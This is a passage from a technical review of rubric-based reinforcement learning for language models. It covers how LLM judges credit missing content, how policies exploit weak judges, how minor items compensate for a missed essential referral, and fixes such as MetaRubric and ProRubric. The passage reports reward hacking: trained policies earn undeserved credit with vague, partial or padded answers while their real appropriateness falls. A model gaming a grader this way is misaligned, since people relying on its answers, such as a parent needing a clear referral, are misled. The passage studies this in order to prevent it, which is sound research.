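| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist feedback | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklist feedback was the only method that improved every benchmark, although Skywork did better on the two general ones. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it shows the gains didn't come simply from using a larger model to score the answers.

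The gains on FollowBench are the most relevant to omissions, because an answer that leaves out one requested item fails the whole test. Checklist feedback helped most with requirements about content, such as a request to consider inflation as well as growth when predicting interest rates. It raised the share of answers that met all such requirements from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists help the policy attend to the whole instruction.

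The FollowBench score also depended on how the checklists were written. It was 75.3 when the larger model wrote them from the instruction and answers to it, and 72.8 when it wrote them from the instruction alone. It is less clear whether seeing answers made the checklists more complete. In a manual review of 50 instructions, the checklists written with answers scored higher for comprehensiveness, 82 to 74, but in GPT-4o's review of 500 instructions, those written without answers scored higher, 69 to 65.

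Checklist scores were much weaker on safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, they identified the better of two answers 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training. One possible reason for the low safety score is that they want each requirement to follow from the user's instruction. This suits requests that list what the user wants, but the parent asked only what to do. The checklist would include the referral only if the model writing it had already learned that an answer about a six-week-old fails without one.

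## How the judge decides whether something is missing

Both formulas in the previous section assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge wrongly decides that S refers the baby to a doctor, S earns the full 5 points for r1, and neither formula can correct the error.

A judge can confirm that an answer contains a referral by finding the sentence that makes it, but to confirm that the referral is missing, the judge has to rule out every sentence, including those that mention doctors without telling the parent to see one.

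### Missing lines and missing facts

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of this difficulty. The researchers removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 language models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. Inserted lines were much easier to find. The three models tested on them scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

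Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which these models use to draw on particular parts of a text. The model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. Consistent with this, writing "missing line" in each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9% to 83.3%, although the model still had to work out which line belonged there. This doesn't help a judge, because anyone who could mark the gap would already know what was missing.

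These models are now well out of date, and the best of them already scored 96% on number sequences. The task also differs from grading with a rubric, because the models could compare two texts line by line, while a rubric judge has to recognise a referral in any wording. But the rubric lists exactly what the judge should look for.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness with newer models and a more realistic task. Their judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. The researchers had removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the intact version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 50%.

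Eight versions of the judge ranked 79% to 94% of pairs of notes correctly when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact had been omitted. About half of the notes with an omission still contained part of the fact or stated it elsewhere, which made the omission harder to catch. But even when the fact was entirely absent, the best version ranked only 69% of pairs correctly.

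Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. In one comparison, adding completeness to the instructions raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, and the share of complete notes from 8.9% to 31.8%.

### Separate checks for each fact

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. The judge then decided whether each fact was in the note. The next table compares this method with others on the same omissions.

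| How the judge checked the note | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 57.0% |
| One overall score, with a list of facts | 63.4% |
| One overall score, with more time to reason | 67.0% |
| One overall score, with both | 69.9% |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 78.6% |

The list helped, but most of the improvement came from making the judge give a verdict on each fact. Detection was still poor when the judge saw only one note, without a complete version to compare it with. The most sensitive practical method, a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them, flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones.

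People miss many omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that the gap between catching omissions and catching factual errors is specific to language models.

The test may also have favored the method of separate checks, because Fox and colleagues built their test notes in a similar way, by listing facts from transcripts. They respond that a cruder checklist method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, did about as well. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems.

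A rubric already lists what to check, so these results support giving a separate verdict on each criterion rather than one rating for the whole answer. They don't show which method trains the better policy. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a single rating, which may have helped because the judge could consider things the rubric didn't mention.

That ability may be fragile. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that looked for faults by comparing texts. Each judge was tested with and without a record that had gaps. Of 24 faults that fell in the gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the texts alone, but only one when it was also given the record and the record was presented as authoritative. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. In nearly all the misses, the judge reported no fault. If rubrics have the same effect, a judge that would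 normally notice the missing referral might overlook it when given a rubric without r1.

### Weak and strong judges in training

In these tests the judge's mistakes had no effect on the texts. During training, they affect what the policy learns, so answers that wrongly earn credit become more common.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their main experiments. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training.

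Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated how much of that credit the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge starts crediting the policy's answer to the parent for r1 and r2, but all three panel judges find no referral in it. The exploitation rate for this answer is then 5 / (5 + 3), or 62.5%.

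The first three rows of the table compare the judges' verdicts on answers written before training with the panel's majority verdict. The last row shows the exploitation rate during training.

| | Weak judge, medicine | Strong judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the panel's | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Credit that the panel would refuse | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
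| Refusals that the panel would credit | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21% | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

All four columns contain more mistaken credit than mistaken refusals. Mistaken credit rewards an answer that omits the referral, while a mistaken refusal fails to reward an answer that includes it.

The exploitation rate of 65% is the share of new credit that was undeserved, not the share of the policy's total reward. It can also rise when real improvement slows, since mistakes then make up more of the new credit. But the damage also appeared on HealthBench, which the researchers graded with another model. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

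Larger policies didn't solve the problem. With the weak judge in medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and ended about 25 points higher. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Their panel also consists of language models, which may make some of the same mistakes as the training judges. Because the formula requires all three panel models to reject a criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues regard the exploitation rates as lower bounds.

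### How judges credit missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the training judges gave credit that the panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the mistake in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. The table gives the shares of the three main types, with invented examples from the parent's case.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the judge credits |
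|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | names danger signs and says to call an ambulance if any appear | a list of danger signs |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | says to have the baby medically assessed today | "Fever can be serious at this age" |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | says to have the baby medically assessed today | "A doctor can help if the fever lasts several days" |

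The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and changed little during training. The policy could therefore earn mistaken credit with ordinary vague or partial answers, without discovering an unusual trick.

The partial matches occurred even though the instructions told the judge to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. Splitting a compound criterion in two would prevent this mistake, though the researchers didn't test that. When they compared judges with medical experts, grading each criterion in a separate call changed agreement by less than 1.5 percentage points.

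The instructions also contained an exception that could hide omissions. If a criterion introduces examples with words such as "including", an answer needs to mention only some of them. An answer that mentions only grunting would get full credit for "names danger signs, including grunting and blue skin". The panel followed the same instructions, so this wouldn't count as a mistake in the exploitation rate. A rubric writer who considers both signs essential has to say so or give each its own criterion.

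### A stopping signal without a judge

Calling three large models for every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how close the policy comes to answering as it would if it could see the rubric:

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to a question.
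2. They calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in its instructions, and again without it.
3. They subtract one result from the other and average over all the answers and questions:

gap = log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric

A log-probability is zero when an outcome is certain and becomes more negative as the outcome becomes less likely. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy depends less on the rubric.

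Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. The training judge's own score kept rising until near the end, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the best value of the gap would have left the panel score at most 0.13% below its highest value. Stopping at the highest training reward would have left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below.

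The gap can't show that the rubric itself is missing a criterion. If the parent's rubric lacked r1, the policy could learn to follow the rubric exactly and still never make a referral.

The same experiment also shows how much a policy can include when it is given the judge's rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. The policy may have been able to produce many of the missing items without the rubric, but not to identify that the answer needed them. It may also have copied them from the rubric, because a criterion such as "says to have the baby medically assessed today" contains the advice that the answer should give.

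### Credit that survives deletion

The judge's most extreme mistake is to credit a criterion when the required information or action is absent. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this vacuous credit. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking for the location or giving a schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

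To find out how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as correct during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. In one, it removed everything needed to meet a particular criterion but kept the general statements. In the other, a control, it kept the needed content but removed general statements that didn't help to meet the criterion. The table shows how often a criterion that the judge had credited in the original answer was still credited after the edit.

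| Judge | After deleting the required content | After deleting general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With perfect edits and a perfect judge, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The control shows that deleting text doesn't by itself lose an answer much credit. Compared with the control, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

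The experiments on reward models lacked a similar test, which would have been to delete the referral from an answer and score it again. The exact percentages depend on how well GPT-5.5 made the edits, because an answer that kept part of the required content could deserve some credit. Some of the original answers may also have lacked that content, in which case the judge had already given credit for something missing.

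### How one mistake reverses an advantage

Vacuous credit for a single criterion can change which answers training encourages. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the parent, and none gives a medicine dose. Under the credit formula, each answer starts with 2 of the 12 points. The second answer advises the parent to keep feeding the baby and remarks that doctors see many fevers, and the judge wrongly counts this remark as a referral.

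| Answer | Points with the mistake | Advantage | Points after correction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral and danger signs | 10 | +3 | 10 | +4.25 |
| Feeding advice and the remark about doctors | 8 | +1 | 3 | −2.75 |
| Danger signs and how to take the temperature | 6 | −1 | 6 | +0.25 |
| How to take the temperature and feeding advice | 4 | −3 | 4 | −1.75 |

All figures are in twelfths of the full reward. Correcting the mistake lowers the average from 7 to 5.75. The second answer's advantage becomes negative, so training now discourages it. The third answer's advantage becomes positive, although nothing about that answer has changed.

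The result is worse if the judge credits r1 in every answer, because r1 then no longer distinguishes between them. The points become 10, 8, 11 and 9, and the third answer now scores higher than the only one that contains a referral.

Undeserved credit reverses an advantage only if it puts an answer on the other side of the average. Suppose the judge's only error had been to credit the third answer with feeding advice it doesn't contain. That answer would have scored 7 instead of 6, and the average would have been 6 instead of 5.75. The four advantages would have been +4, −3, +1 and −2, with the same signs as after the correction.

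### Checking coverage as well as satisfaction

Fan and Yoon's method, also called MetaRubric, tries to prevent vacuous credit by asking the judge for three scores on each criterion, all between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the criterion, and coverage whether it contains the required information or action. Support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up. The lowest score counts:

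criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

For the remark about doctors, a judge might give 0.8 for satisfaction, 0 for coverage and 0.7 for support. These scores average 0.5, but their minimum is 0. The separate satisfaction score lets the judge penalize an answer that covers the timing but gets it wrong, such as one that tells the parent to have the baby assessed next week.

The weakness of this method is that one judge gives all three scores in the same reply, so if it mistakes the remark for a referral, it may also give a high coverage score. Fan and Yoon add a second check with a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, which answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. In the parent's case, one question might be when a doctor should see the baby, with "today" as one of four options. If the policy's answer contains no referral, Qwen3-1.7B has no basis for choosing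 "today".

The reader might still answer correctly by guessing or using its own knowledge. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept only training questions that the reader got wrong without seeing the policy's answer. They weighted the reader's score at 0.3 and the rubric score at 1.

MetaRubric also pairs each training question with a version in which one important fact is different. If the six-week-old became a six-year-old, for example, the same fever would no longer justify r1 by itself, so the policy would have to learn when a referral is needed instead of adding one to every answer. During training, a model also rewrites rubric criteria whose wording lets vague answers earn credit. In the stent case, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and brings the judge's verdicts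 closer to those of a reference panel.

### What MetaRubric improved

Fan and Yoon trained three small models on medical questions to compare MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO. On HealthBench-Hard, MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher, but these scores cover only the accuracy axis, not completeness. The largest gains, 6 to 20.4 points, were on PubMedQA, where the policy chooses between yes, no and maybe, so they don't show that it leaves out less.

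The reader's results are more relevant to omissions. Using the policy's answers, the reader correctly answered 31.1% to 33.6% of the questions about HealthBench-Hard cases when the policy was trained with ordinary GRPO, and 34.9% to 36.9% when it was trained with MetaRubric. The MetaRubric policy's answers therefore seem to contain slightly more of the needed facts, although MetaRubric also rewarded policies for this during training. The scores are low partly because the reader is a very small model and may miss facts that are there.

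The three-score check accounts for only part of the improvement. Using the satisfaction score alone and removing a related check on unsupported claims lowered the smaller Qwen model's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points, while keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.17. For the same model, a variant of GRPO without any of these changes scored 13.28, above MetaRubric's 13.02. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so small differences like this may be due to chance. They also didn't repeat the deletion test with the three-score judge, so they didn't directly measure whether that judge gives less vacuous credit.

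## When minor items make up for a missed essential one

Answer A, which has no referral, still ties with answer B, which has only the referral, even if the rubric is complete and the judge makes no mistakes. This tie is an example of compensation, in which an answer scored by a weighted sum makes up for missing an essential item by including enough minor ones.

In the instructions for their rubric-writing model, Gunjal and colleagues defined a criterion as Essential if an answer that misses it is invalid. But when the points are added up, that answer loses only the criterion's 5 points, and meeting a few minor criteria can make up for them.

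### A fixed price for every item

With positive criteria only, a weighted sum gives the policy this expected reward:

expected reward = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is the probability that the policy's answer meets it. Making an item 10 percentage points more likely adds a tenth of its share of the total weight to the expected reward, however hard the item is and whatever else the answer contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about urgency with a reminder to drink fluids. If both have the same weight, they earn the same reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while the reminder takes almost none.

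The paper reproduces a rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8.

The researchers present this as an argument about what the reward favours and don't claim that it proves what training will do. To test it, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medical questions and rubrics from RubricHub, then scored its answers on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. They measured coverage with the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. They measured appropriateness with the physicians' consensus criteria, which check, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

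Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run that saved the policy along the way, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps. Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in about two-thirds of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

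In one test case, which is close to the parent's question, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." One consensus criterion requires advice that is urgent enough without being alarmist, with any emergency referral stated clearly. The other requires the answer either to ask for the missing context or to cover the likely situations. The trained policy's answer ran to 10,890 characters and failed both criteria.

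An answer can fail the first of these criteria by omitting the referral or by burying it. In another of the paper's examples, the advice to call 911 appears only after 2,165 characters. The fall in appropriateness therefore doesn't measure omissions alone, although a worried parent may also miss a buried referral.

### Groups that count only as a whole

The paper's repair, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups before training, following the phases of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if the answer complies with every criterion in it:

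group verdict sₖ = product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k

group weight Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over the same criteria

reward = Σ (Wₖ × sₖ) / Σ Wₖ

The value of qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, so failing one criterion makes the whole product 0. For a negative criterion, complying means avoiding the fault.

Suppose the parent's criteria form the groups {r1, r5}, {r2} and {r3, r4}, with weights of 7, 3 and 2. The table gives all scores in twelfths of the full reward.

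| Answer | Credit formula | {r1, r5} | {r2} | {r3, r4} | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

A's score falls to 5/12 while B's stays at 7/12, so they no longer tie. If the policy writes S, A, B, C and D, B's advantage rises from −1 to +0.2 twelfths, and A's falls from −1 to −1.8 twelfths. The empty answer no longer gets any points for not giving a dose.

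This result depends on the grouping. Grouping the referral with the danger signs would be just as natural, because both tell the parent when to get help. With the groups {r1, r2}, {r3, r4} and {r5}, A scores 4/12 and B scores 2/12. B gets no credit for its referral because it doesn't list danger signs.

The car accident rubric has a similar problem. Its first group, worth 59 of the 233 points, requires the answer both to send the user for urgent evaluation and to advise against eating or drinking beforehand. An answer that includes the referral but omits the fasting advice should earn nothing for that group. An answer without the referral can still earn all 174 points from the other three groups. ProRubric stops items from making up for one another within a group, but not across groups.

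### How grouping changes the incentive

Grouping also changes how much the policy gains by including an item more often. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the gain is:

change in expected reward per unit of pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ W) × product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group

The feeding advice, r4, shares a group with the thermometer instructions, r3. Under the credit formula, r4's rate is always 1/12, or about 0.08. With grouping, it is 2/12 times the probability that the answer also contains r3. That comes to about 0.02 if the policy gives thermometer instructions in 10% of its answers, and 0.15 if it gives them in 90%. Grouping therefore gives little credit for adding an isolated item and the most for adding the last one missing from a group.

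The same formula weakens r5, the penalty for giving a dose without advising contact with a clinician. If the policy rarely refers the baby to a doctor, its answers have usually lost the group's credit already, so leaving out the dose adds little reward. Adding a dose to A would not lower its score.

ProRubric tries to catch faults like this with a failure clause. A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph that ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the group earns nothing. The clause can cover faults that no criterion mentions, including a risky and unnecessary test. Under a weighted sum, an answer could make up for a deduction by adding more items, but it can't make up for triggering a failure clause by meeting the group's other criteria.

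The judge returns one verdict for each paragraph, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. ProRubric therefore relies on the judge to detect when part of a long requirement is missing. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges most often gave mistaken credit by accepting answers that met only part of a compound criterion. If a judge makes this mistake with a group, the answer gets the group's full weight.

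### What an omission costs before training

The paper also includes a deletion test, in which the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how much each reward changed. "Grouped" means the original criteria in ProRubric's groups, without rewriting or failure clauses. The figures are points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
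| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, removing an answer's key advice and naming one extra item would raise its score by about 6 points, if the two effects are additive.

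Compensation alone doesn't explain why deleting the advice lowered the score so little. The medical rubrics have around 30 criteria, so missing one of average weight should lower the score by about 3 points. It fell by only 0.9, no more than it changed after a harmless paraphrase. The judge may have still credited the missing advice, as judges often did in Fan and Yoon's deletion test, or the original answer may not have met the criterion.

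ProRubric raised the penalty for the deletion only to 2.2 points. At least before training, it did more to discourage easy additions than omissions, by giving less credit for naming items and penalizing the unnecessary test.

### Testing other explanations

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Each table row that involves training shows the average of three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

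| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical items | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
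| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the policy had to be brief.

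Tripling the weight of critical items didn't help either. That version also removed the credit for formatting and duplicate criteria and penalized unnecessary tests. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices, since weights only rescale each contribution before the sum. Leaving out a referral lowers the score more when the referral has a higher weight, but other items can still make up for it.

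A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from its starting model. The strongest penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage ended only 1.8 points above the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little. Weaker penalties left appropriateness at 26 to 28. Combining a moderate penalty with ProRubric worked better, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage.

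Scores fell after training whichever judge was used, but the size of the fall varied. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, the policy trained with a weighted sum at 14.4 and the ProRubric policy at 20.3. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was only 8.2 points.

To check the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers instead of training it with a reward. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so training on this dataset doesn't necessarily make answers worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the imitation data also covered other subjects.

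Changing only the aggregation, with the wording of every criterion unchanged, raised appropriateness by 8.9 points with groups and 10.7 with one overall rating. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes part of the fall in appropriateness, but most of the fall remained under every version in the table that kept learning.

Missing criteria may explain some of the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. When the ProRubric researchers added one criterion to the weighted sum, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. They caution that this criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected.

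### How much ProRubric improves

With an 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. The untrained models scored higher at both sizes, 54.1 for the smaller and 62.5 for the larger. The researchers see this as a trade-off, because the untrained models' cautious answers met far fewer of the conversation-specific criteria.

Imitation training avoided that trade-off on HealthBench. At 4 billion parameters, it matched ProRubric on coverage and scored almost 30 points higher on appropriateness. But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left accuracy almost unchanged.

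ProRubric's success also doesn't seem to depend on its strict all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit within groups did about as well, and so did a single rating of the original criteria. In all of these versions, no item earns a separate reward. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

The weighted sum did less harm outside medicine. The researchers tested 200 prompts in each of four areas, using the same general criteria for appropriateness. With the weighted sum, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all four areas. But on ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, it scored 61.1 compared with 62.9, partly because it sometimes left out niche methods.

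DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than clinicians, scored all these answers. On HealthBench's set of physician-labelled verdicts, its agreement score with physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. On emergency referrals, both scored 0.65. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which might have favoured the method. However, groups written by another model gave a similar result in the one run that tested them (38.1 compared with 39.8).

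### The cost of all-or-nothing groups

The car accident rubric's 32 criteria form four groups, averaging eight criteria each. If a policy meets each of eight criteria independently in 80% of its answers, 17% of its answers complete the group, and the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers does so is 77%. If it meets each criterion only half the time, these figures drop to 0.4% and 3%. When none of the eight answers completes the group, the group doesn't affect their advantages, so an answer that meets seven of its criteria gets no more credit from the group than one that meets none.

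The single-group version of ProRubric shows this drawback in practice. For 63% to 66% of questions, all eight answers received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those questions. This version's coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but its appropriateness was the same.

All-or-nothing rewards can work well for a policy that often succeeds. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained the model Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions and measured how often its answers met every criterion. That rate rose from 51.4% before training to 58.1% with an all-or-nothing reward, 55.7% with a mixed reward and 53.6% with a reward for the share of criteria met. The test favoured the all-or-nothing reward, since both counted only complete answers. The model also met every criterion about half the time before training, so it would often have had successes to learn from.

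If a policy almost never refers a baby to a doctor, and the referral shares a group with several other hard items, the first few answers to include it may get no reward. Putting the referral in a small group, or giving partial credit, would make referring easier to learn.

### Other ways to limit compensation

A stricter approach is to make essential items a condition for any reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The reward falls to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If r1 were the parent's only essential criterion, A would score 0 however many minor items it met. If every sampled answer missed the referral, all the rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. The complete method beat a reward based only on checking the final answer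 by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. It also changed how the criteria were checked, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for essential items.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar veto to mistakes. If the judge confirms that an answer contains a listed Pitfall, the answer loses the credit from its positive criteria, much like a failure clause that covers the whole answer rather than one group. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead represents the rubric as a graph of dependencies between criteria and adjusts their scores accordingly. A rubric could then reduce the credit for feeding advice when the answer omits the referral, but a person or model would have to specify that link for each question.

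Fan and Yoon keep the weighted sum but change the weights during training. MetaRubric shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy keeps missing, but always weights a must-have criterion above a comparable nice-to-have one. This prevents any single minor item from outweighing the referral, but several together still can.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from exam scoring:

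probability of meeting a criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here z is the overall quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. The reward is the value of z that best fits the full pattern of verdicts, so two answers with the same number of points can receive different rewards.

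With Qwen3.5-4B, this method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum, averaged across four datasets. In medicine and science, the gains on all but the easiest criteria were 2.8 to 5.6 points. Two other policies showed almost no overall gain, and Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once. The method also measures how difficult a criterion is, not how important it is. It assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, but an otherwise excellent answer can leave out the advice to take a sick baby to a doctor.

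## When rewarding coverage produces padded and less accurate answers

Answer C earned full marks under the credit formula, the deduction formula and ProRubric's groups, although only 6 of its 20 statements are both needed and correct. None of the parent's criteria mentions padding, and the only one that penalizes a mistake concerns medicine doses. Training on this rubric would favour C over D because C also explains how to take a temperature.

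Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which two models gave concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The detailed answers were typically three to four times as long as the concise ones and scored higher.

Judges seem to reward the criteria an answer covers, and may not reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually covered more criteria and tended to score higher with all six judges, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But two models that wrote about 230 and 520 characters per answer had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868).

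Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364 after training with the paper's rubrics, and to 425 with rubrics written by people. According to the paper, a policy that gives short answers can still exploit a rubric.

### What the criteria check for

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts in RubricHub, then measured how often the policy's answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge.

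| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Gives a safety warning or disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
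| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something else | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

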